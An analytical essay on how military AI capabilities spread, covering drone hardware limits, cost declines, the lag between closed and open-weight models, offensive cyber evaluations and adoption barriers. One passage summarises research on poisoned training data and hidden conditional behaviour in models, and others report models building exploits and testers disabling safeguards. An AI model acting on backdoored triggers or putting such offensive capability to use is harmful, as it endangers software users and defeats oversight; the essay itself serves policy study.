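The main constraint on a small drone is what it can carry. A better model usually needs a more powerful chip, which draws more electricity and needs a heavier battery. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Models that combine images with language-based reasoning might make the harder judgements, but they run far too slowly on a drone for combat.

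The 30 per cent figure compares models, so it does not mean that 30 per cent more drones miss. When a pilot has already chosen the target, the software has an easier task than in a laboratory test where it must find and name everything in a picture. Expendable weapons also don't justify much hardware, and Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, says in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that there is little point in putting an expensive model on a drone that flies once. CSIS also found that small specialised models analysed drone footage much more accurately than one comprehensive model. The gap between models is more of an obstacle to full autonomy, where the drone would have to find and judge targets alone.

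Data problems may be harder to fix than hardware problems. The robotaxi company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and it still employs remote staff to help cars out of difficult situations. Civilian cars have to meet stricter safety standards than weapons, but no armed force has comparable data for a battlefield it has never fought on. More data can also cause new faults. Steckler describes self-driving systems that swerved so aggressively after being trained on crash data that they crashed more often.

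Adversaries also try to distort the data. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data.

Many armed forces have not organised the data they own. In 2024 a US Army project manager said the service's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. Ukraine's labelled footage probably gives it a greater advantage over such a force than any model it uses, because anyone can download the open-source models. Steckler thinks sustained research may remove many of the technical limits, and the chips are already improving.

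### The case for separate military models

Some critics think armed forces should not convert commercial models at all. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the debate about AI and weapons has focused on hypothetical biological and nuclear risks and neglected surveillance and targeting, which armed forces already use AI for. Commercial models learn from personal information that companies scrape from the web or buy from data brokers, and the same information can help to identify and locate people. They conclude that commercial models already link personal data to military target lists.

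The paper offers weak evidence that commercial foundation models are already being put to military use. It cites Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israel used in Gaza and which depend on personal data, but acknowledges that these are not foundation models. Its examples of commercial models are mostly proposals and sales pitches, such as a suggestion that OpenAI's image generator could help Pentagon computers to interpret battlefields. Its evidence that military use is possible is stronger. In one demonstration, someone combined a commercial face-recognition service with a foundation model to infer strangers' names and jobs. However, an intelligence service could often buy such data from brokers instead of extracting it from a model.

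Khlaaf and colleagues make a stronger case on security. Attackers can plant harmful examples in web pages that developers later use for training, or hide behaviour in a model that appears only under certain conditions. An army that adopts the model inherits these weaknesses and usually cannot trace where its training data came from. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial models.

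They also accept that insulation would not solve everything, since a military-only model would still make mistakes and an enemy who could observe its outputs might still extract some of its training data. They leave open whether an armed force could build such a model without commercial sources.

Developing large general models separately for military use would be very expensive. If a leading model cost $300 million one year, and costs kept growing at the rate Epoch AI estimates, matching the leading model two years later would cost about $3.7 billion. The United States could afford that out of the $29.5 billion it has requested for military AI infrastructure, but most countries could not, so in practice they must choose between a commercial model and a much weaker one.

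Running an open-weight model on isolated military computers is a cheaper compromise, but it would not remove personal data or hidden behaviour from the weights.

A medium-sized country could easily build a separate small model for its drones, since Ukrainian firms train theirs on modest datasets at low cost. But most of these firms started from open-source models, and strictly insulating military development from civilian AI would remove that head start. A government at war would probably accept the security risk of using open-source models to save time, especially if it expected its opponent to do the same.

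## How falling costs widen access

The third premise is that an AI advance soon comes within reach of many actors, partly because its cost falls. Training a model to match a level of performance that someone has already reached does get cheaper, and so does running a model to get answers of a given quality. But training a new frontier model gets more expensive every year.

### Training costs

Frontier training costs rise because each new model uses more computation than the last. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Total spending has grown even faster since. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone,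 a sum that probably includes the cost of serving customers.

Once someone has reached a level of performance, the cost of matching it falls because chips deliver more computation per dollar and developers find algorithms that need less computation. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

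The rate at which computing requirements fall is much less certain for language models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Epoch AI puts the factor at about six.

The high figure comes from a LessWrong forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. For each score on a combined test index, the post identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least computation, and measures how fast that minimum fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The average is not very reliable, because the falls ranged from 2-fold at one score level to nearly 30,000-fold at another.

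A commenter objected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained the result. A rerun without them still gave 16-fold and 44-fold. The commenter then withdrew the objection and agreed that 3-fold was too low for developers who are catching up. The 3-fold estimate covers only the first stage of training, up to 2023.

### The price of running a model

Companies usually charge for a model by the token, a short piece of text such as a word. For *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They used the cheapest provider's price each time. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks (standard tests): GPQA Diamond, which asks hard science questions; a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition;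 and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software. They multiplied these token counts by the prices to calculate the cost of running each test.

They then fitted an equation of this form to each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × (performance) + β₂ × (time)

β₂ measures how fast the price changes when performance stays the same. The main analysis leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer would have little reason to choose it.

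On this measure, the price of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year for science questions, 12-fold for mathematics and 5-fold for software repair. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The software figure is weak because it is based on 13 data points, and its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

To isolate the part of the price fall due to better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing. Among these models, the price of reaching a given score on a science test fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fell by about 30 per cent a year, so the researchers attribute roughly a threefold annual fall to algorithms (4.6 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2). "Algorithms" here includes better training data and distillation,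 in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one.

The price of running the newest models has risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because they are larger and generate much more text while reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on a set of abstract puzzles. So an armed force that accepts last year's performance pays far less than it would have then, but one that always wants the best model may pay more.

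### Why the estimates differ so much

Epoch AI had earlier found that the price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on the same kind of science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored higher and cost $0.12 per million.

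Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI compared prices per token, while Gundlach and colleagues compared the price of finishing the whole test. A reasoning model may be cheap per token but expensive to use because it needs so many tokens. Epoch AI's data also began a year earlier, when the market was very new, and covered far fewer models per test. The fastest price falls had all happened in the latest year, and Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

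Epoch AI has since moved towards the lower figures. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the earlier data less than ideal evidence and puts the fall in cost at roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In one of its examples, a model needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December a newer model needed 5 million. Tokens from the newer model cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year.

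How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance, so a single rate for "AI" hides variation. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a much lower estimate. It finds that from January 2025 to July 2026 the price of any one model fell only about 7 per cent a year. After adjusting for quality, prices per token fell about seven times as fast, or roughly 1.6-fold a year, entirely because better models entered the market. This index follows the average model on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the best value at each level of capability. A buyer who wants a particular capability can pick the cheapest model that has it, so the 5-fold to 10-fold estimate is probably the better guide to access, at least for tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

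Prices could also stop falling for reasons unrelated to the technology. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that providers with spare capacity have been selling below cost to win customers. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, which would also push prices up.

### Frontier performance on a gaming computer

An actor that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware pays no per-token fee. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later EXAONE 4.0 32B, which was developed by the South Korean company LG and can run on one such card, scored 74 per cent.

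Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so Epoch AI thinks the real delay may be somewhat longer. A single graphics card serves only a few users at a time and draws several hundred watts, so it would suit a command post better than a small drone.

This finding is more than a year old, and Epoch AI doesn't seem to have repeated it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's work up to late 2026 and includes no newer measurement for consumer hardware. The closest available measurement covers open-weight models of any size, which have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, but the best of these are generally far too large to run on one gaming card. It is therefore uncertain whether the 6-to-12-month delay still holds.

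### A worked example: the attack on HAWK

If a cost falls by the same factor every year, it follows a simple formula:

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

C₀ is the cost today, r is the factor by which it falls each year, and t is the number of years.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described a better attack on it. The Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break.

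The model use cost about $100,000. With that as C₀, the formula gives:

| Yearly fall (r) | After one year | After two years | Time to reach $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (average model on sale) | $62,500 | about $39,000 | 9.8 years |
| 5 (Gundlach and colleagues, low) | $20,000 | $4,000 | 2.9 years |
| 10 (Gundlach and colleagues, high) | $10,000 | $1,000 | 2 years |

If costs fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, work that only a well-funded organisation would attempt in 2026 would be within an individual's budget by 2028. These costs are for finding a new attack about as difficult as the HAWK attack, which is already free because Anthropic published it with demonstration code.

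The falling cost of reaching a given benchmark score may not carry over to research like the HAWK attack. Benchmark questions are mostly short and have known answers, while the attack took a long search with no guarantee that an answer existed. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that below some size a model may be unable to handle long, varied tasks however well it is trained. If so, cryptographic research would not become cheaper just because small models can match older benchmark scores.

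Costs would probably fall unevenly. *The Price of Intelligence* finds that prices drop in steps, in the months when new models arrive. The price of a given task might not fall until a cheaper model can do it.

The $100,000 also leaves out people's time. The HAWK attack was fairly easy to check because anyone can run it from start to finish. For about the same model cost, Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model took a week, but Anthropic says two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident the method was correct. Lower token prices would not shorten that checking, though better tools might.

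The error could also go the other way, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the fastest price falls at the highest level of performance, and the HAWK attack was near the limit of what models could do. The formula is best treated as a rough range.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Lower costs help everyone, including whoever is already ahead. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a small model. An actor invests i dollars in computing. The price performance of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations that money buys, and the efficiency of algorithms, f_a, determines what performance p those operations produce:

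p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve over time, an actor needs less money to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. An actor with a fixed budget can also reach a higher level than before, which they call the performance effect.

One example of how falling costs widen access involves a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual. The large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability. Later improvements bring such a model within the company's budget, and eventually the individual's. By then the large investor has moved on to something better.

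As a rough illustration, suppose a frontier company spends $1 billion on training a model and a defence ministry has a fixed budget of $10 million. If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls 6-fold a year, and the computation a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year, the cost of matching the company's model falls about 9-fold a year. The ministry could match the original model after about two years. But if the company's training budget grew 3.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for frontier models, it would have reached about $14 billion by then. The company would be outspending the ministry 1,400 to 1, up from 100 to 1.

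The wait depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. It would be about three years with the 3-fold estimate and about one year with the 60-fold estimate.

This calculation assumes that the ministry benefits from every improvement, which is optimistic given how secretive the leading companies have become. Some advances also give larger gains to developers with more computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two such advances, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise describes progress so far as largely biased towards large scales. Distillation instead helps small developers, by letting them train on the outputs of a model they could not afford to build.

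Access can widen while the leader keeps its advantage, and the military value of that advantage depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that many applications have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate program is worth almost nothing. Software that keeps a drone pointed at a vehicle may be approaching a similar ceiling, at least in good visibility, and latecomers would then catch up. In a direct contest, however, a small lead can be worth a lot, as when one trading program is slightly faster than another. Attack and defence in computer networks seem closer to this case.

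A leader could also use its better model defensively, to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works only if the repairs reach users in time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users.

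## How quickly others reproduce a new capability

Falling costs help other actors only if they can work out how to build an AI capability or obtain a copy of it. The third premise therefore also depends on the reproduction lag, which is the time between when a leading developer first demonstrates a capability and when others match it. In 2026, most estimates of this lag for general-purpose models fall between three and ten months. Much of that range comes from differences in which capabilities people test and how they measure the lag.

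### How one developer's result becomes another's

Competitors can sometimes reproduce a new capability quickly even when its developer withholds the method. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI did not publish the training method and hid most of the reasoning from users. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later. DeepSeek had more to go on than OpenAI's announcement, because every major laboratory was already publishing research on longer computation by mid-2024, as *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes.

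Published methods save competitors some of the work of finding their own. DeepSeek described R1's training in a paper, and within days a Berkeley team led by the doctoral student Jiayi Pan reproduced the training's central effect in a tiny model for about $30. That model could only solve a number puzzle, so the team had reproduced the method but nothing close to R1's abilities.

If a developer releases a model's weights, others can use its capabilities without having to reproduce them. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and anyone with enough chips could run it from that day. The number of chips needed does limit who can run the largest models. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which would fill the memory of 14 H100 chips even at one byte per weight.

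Distillation, or training one model to imitate a stronger one, needs only the stronger model's answers to many questions, not its weights. In March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $500 collecting 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train Alpaca, a small model based on Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca handled simple instructions much as the OpenAI model did. Companies usually forbid competitors to distil their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting millions of exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts.

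Staff take knowledge with them when they change employers. Three researchers left Meta and Google DeepMind in 2023 to found the French company Mistral, and two of them had worked on LLaMA. Mistral's first model, released that September, scored 112 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released in July and ten times the size, scored 114.

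Theft is harder to document. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software for the benefit of China. Those files would help someone build a supercomputer rather than copy a particular model. Model weights have leaked at least once, when somebody posted a copy of LLaMA online about a week after Meta gave it to approved researchers in February 2023. There seems to be no public case of anyone stealing the weights of a leading closed model, but a successful thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

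Developers can also reach the same capability independently. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), it succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs when AISI tested it weeks later. OpenAI could hardly have copied Mythos Preview in that time, since developing a leading model takes months. The two companies had probably been taking similar approaches with similar amounts of hardware.

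### Two factoring records in 16 days

Two records in cryptography show how quickly a second team can match a result when the software is open. RSA is a widely used encryption method. Anyone who can split the large public number in an RSA key into its two prime factors can read the messages encrypted with that key. From 2020, the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits.

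PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports two factoring records in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with Devin, the company's coding agent. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude 16 days later. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

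Each of these records needed about 2.6 times as much computation as the one before, according to the standard formula for the usual factoring method. The first came six years after its predecessor, and the second came 16 days later. The software was already public, so a lack of mathematical knowledge cannot explain the six-year wait. Skilled labour, spare chips and interest in trying were probably scarce. Coding agents reduced the need for labour.

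Weis may well have started before Lu announced the first record, so the 16 days may not be the time it took to copy Lu's result. But neither team needed the other's help. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of data-centre chips.

### Measuring the lag

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, because the release dates and many of the scores are public. The usual method is to take the best open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December 2026, using an index from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

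Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights. It then grew by a day for every day that passed without a better open model, so an estimate made on release days will give a shorter lag than an average over the whole year. Extrapolating from past lags is also risky. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found a three-month lag.

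Another limitation of looking backwards is that it counts only leads that have already ended. If the newest closed models have made an unusually large advance, the method cannot show how long others will need to match it.

Epoch AI's average lag of four months covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model on its index and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and the difference at about 7 points.

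The four months and the 8 points do not seem to agree. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take almost seven months:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

This is partly because Epoch AI's test for catching up is lenient. Epoch AI estimates each score many times from resampled benchmark results, and an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of those samples. If the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

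Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, shows how much this matters:

| Model | Release | Index score (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 (149.4–152.6) |

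Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6, which gives a lag of 153 days, or five months. But their intervals overlap, so the two models could plausibly be equal. GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model whose interval lies wholly above Kimi's, and its release date gives a lag of 130 days, or just over four months. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it was 7.5 points behind the leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, which equals six and a half months at 14 points a year.

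The rest of the discrepancy is because progress was faster than average during this period. The leading score rose 8.6 points in the 156 days between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 20 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes less than five months. A planner who wants to know when others will have a model at least as good should probably use the stricter figure of six months, since the lenient one counts slightly weaker models as equals.

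Progress has apparently sped up since then. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, and Epoch AI reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. That is about 27 points a year, though a rate based on two record-setting models is rough. At that rate, a four-month lag would mean a gap of 9 points, compared with fewer than 5 at the earlier rate. Followers could stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grew.

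### Different tests give different lags

Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot study. Consistent with this, results from spring 2026 show open models trailing closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. These figures come from about 110 comparisons, each measuring the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass a given score.

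The longer figure is probably closer to the truth for unfamiliar work, but it has its own problems. Some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Several of the private benchmarks are also not fully private. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on another fairly unusual test, which asks models to reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

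Even for a single model, the measured time to catch up can depend on the benchmark. R1 overtook o1-preview on Epoch AI's index after 130 days. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis used tests they considered typical of early reasoning models. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up on those tests, with an updated version of R1 closing the gap in May 2025.

Cloutier and colleagues divide language models into three eras and find that the catch-up time has halved with each one. In the latest era, in which models carry out long tasks as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Three eras are too few to establish a trend, especially because the researchers chose the models and tests that define them. The average catch-up time reported by Epoch AI rose slightly over part of the same period.

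### The lag in cyber attack

Among the AI skills that have been measured well, cyber attack is probably the one of most direct military interest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models released in the first half of 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

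The estimate combines two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or reverse-engineering it. The tasks range from those suited to people with little security experience to those for experts with more than ten years of it, though only eight are at expert level. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier.

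The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. On one of them, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step corporate attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so success on them is little evidence that a model could break into a well-guarded military network.

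A US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar results. It rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, level with a February 2026 model on cyber tasks and with a December 2025 model overall. It also found GLM-5.2 less capable on cyber tasks than newer closed models such as Claude Opus 4.8. However, the models that GLM-5.2 matched all predated Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large advances made by those two models.

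Epoch AI's data note *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag had "broadly held". Kimi's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, and the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither completed AISI's hardest network. Open models therefore stayed about as far behind as before, despite one of the largest jumps in capability that AISI had recorded.

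### Equal scores and unequal abilities

An open model can match a closed one on general benchmarks and still lack an important skill. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was just over four months behind on Epoch AI's index. The US standards agency NIST then tested whether it could write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, in 0 of 41 cases, while the most capable models averaged 20.

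The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with cyber attacks, so answers collected from Claude would contain few good examples of that work. Government testers had switched off some of the safeguards on the American models and were measuring skills that a competitor could not easily copy through the public service. This is a hypothesis, since nobody outside Moonshot knows exactly how the company trained Kimi K3.

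Any delay that safeguards caused in the spread of this skill was short. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's separate experiment with Firefox also produced working attacks on real software.

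Benchmarks can also mislead about everyday work. Cloutier and colleagues say Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they prefer Fable for daily use. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to developers training on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks. An armed force that chose a model by its scores could likewise find it less useful than expected.

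Closed developers may also have advantages that are harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that closed developers will pull ahead in at least one technical area, possibly by training continuously on feedback from their users. Competitors can't download that feedback. An earlier Interconnects article describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

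### Unreleased models and withheld methods

All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but its developer has had the model for longer. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable 5. Adding 114 days to a four-month lag gives nearly eight months between a company having a capability and the public being able to download a model that matches it.

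Followers also have their models for some time before releasing them. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before it published the weights, and must have had the model earlier. The lag between two developers may therefore be shorter than the lag between a developer and the public. If the concern is a rival state with close ties to a leading laboratory, the date that laboratory finishes training matters more than the date it releases the weights.

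Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview tested whether withholding a model keeps its capability scarce. Only selected defenders got access, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks, and an open-weight model had similar exploit-building skills about five months after the announcement. Five months is roughly the usual lag, so restricting access does not seem to have lengthened it much. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic announced what the model could do, which showed every competitor that the capability was achievable. A developer that kept quiet might hold its lead for longer, though GPT-5.5's arrival within weeks suggests that competitors can develop such a capability without knowing that someone else has.

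Publishing a finished result can remove the lag, as it did with the HAWK attack. Secrecy probably works best for a specific discovery like this, which others may not think to look for. It works less well for general ability, because several companies are pursuing it at once with similar methods.

The evidence supports the third premise for capabilities that a leading company has shown in public. Other developers usually match them within a year, and often within six months. Ukraine took about a year to turn promised self-guiding drones into working weapons, so an army with a similar timetable could lose its exclusive access to a model before it had built a working weapon with it.

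A few developers, most of them Chinese, do most of the work of matching the frontier, and everyone else relies on them to publish their models' weights. They may not always do so, and Alibaba already offers Qwen3-Max only as a service. If the other leading developers did the same, most states and armed groups would wait much longer for a copy they could control, while the strongest competitors would remain as close to the frontier as before.

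## Why access is not yet military capability

An army that has downloaded a leading model, and can afford to run it, may still be years away from fighting any better. It first has to choose uses for the model, connect it to its own data, train people to work with it and change how units operate. The second and third premises leave out these steps, which matter a great deal to the fourth because the longer adoption takes, the more time rivals have to notice and respond.

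### Money and organisation

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory also helps to predict who gains from an innovation, based on how much money ("financial intensity") and organisational change it requires. Expensive innovations that fit existing habits favour rich states, which are usually strong already, while cheap but disruptive ones can favour newcomers, which have fewer habits to change. Very few forces adopt innovations that are both expensive and disruptive.

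Aircraft carriers require both money and organisational skill. According to an article about Horowitz's book in the magazine *Al Jundi*, the Soviet Union had the money, and naval experts who had learned from Germany's experience, but never built a carrier comparable to the American ones. Part of the difficulty was organisational. A rival can't buy the years of joint practice that a carrier's pilots, deck crews, escorts and supply ships need.

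Horowitz also applies the theory to suicide bombing, which costs almost nothing. Long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA never took it up, while many newer groups did, and Horowitz attributes this partly to the older groups' settled ways of operating. So a low price doesn't guarantee adoption. The falling cost of AI reduces financial intensity but does little to reduce the organisational change that adoption requires.

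Horowitz nevertheless expected AI to spread fairly quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he argued that if military algorithms remain similar to civilian ones, advances will probably reach armed forces around the world faster, and first movers will find it harder to keep a lead in narrow applications. This is compatible with the theory if "reach" means access rather than military capability.

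Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote *Engines of Power*, makes a related argument about whole economies in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024). Ding argues that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, and uses "diffusion" broadly enough to include adoption. On this view, the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that used new technologies across many industries, whether or not they had invented them.

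Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, applies Ding's argument to the US Air Force and lists four things that helped earlier general-purpose technologies to spread:

- a larger pool of engineers who understood the technology
- engineers placed in the organisations that would use it
- experiments in real work
- feedback between users, engineers and researchers

An air force with slightly worse models but an AI engineer in every squadron might get more from AI than one with the best models and no engineers.

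Ding's evidence comes mainly from economic growth over decades, where average productivity matters most. In a war, however, one narrow capability can matter a great deal, as codebreaking did in the Second World War. Ding and Dafoe partly address this by comparing electricity with the submarine, which appeared in the same period but was not a general-purpose technology. AI probably has applications of both kinds. Using it throughout an army's logistics resembles electrification, but a small specialist team can use it to find flaws in an enemy's software.

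### Eight kinds of barrier

Steckler gives the most detailed account of what slows adoption, based on interviews and service as an army aviation officer. The paper uses autonomous drones as its main example and sorts the barriers into eight classes. It then considers what would happen to each class in a total war between the United States and a rival of similar strength.

| Barrier | American example | Likely effect of a major war |
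|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry enough computing power for difficult judgements | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The army treated drones as aids to helicopters | Resistance at first, then acceptance |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices divided the purchase of one armed drone between them | Much faster procedures |
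| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly blocked the retirement of the Global Hawk drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industrial limits | Drone makers rely on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Higher output, but some parts take years to replace |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013 and gained clearance for operations in 2019 | Shorter tests, but a minimum standard of safety |
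| Integration | Units received new drones without guidance on how to fight with them | Still highly complex, however urgent the war |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some faster steps, but commanders keep their authority |

Steckler expects war to remove most political and bureaucratic barriers, and cultural ones after some painful lessons, while the remaining barriers would shrink but not disappear. Ukraine's F-16s show how long integration can take, even for a proven weapon and a country fighting for survival. The United States agreed to send the jets in May 2023, and top Ukrainian pilots soon began training, but the first jets did not arrive until August 2024. Ukraine then needed several more months before it could fly them consistently.

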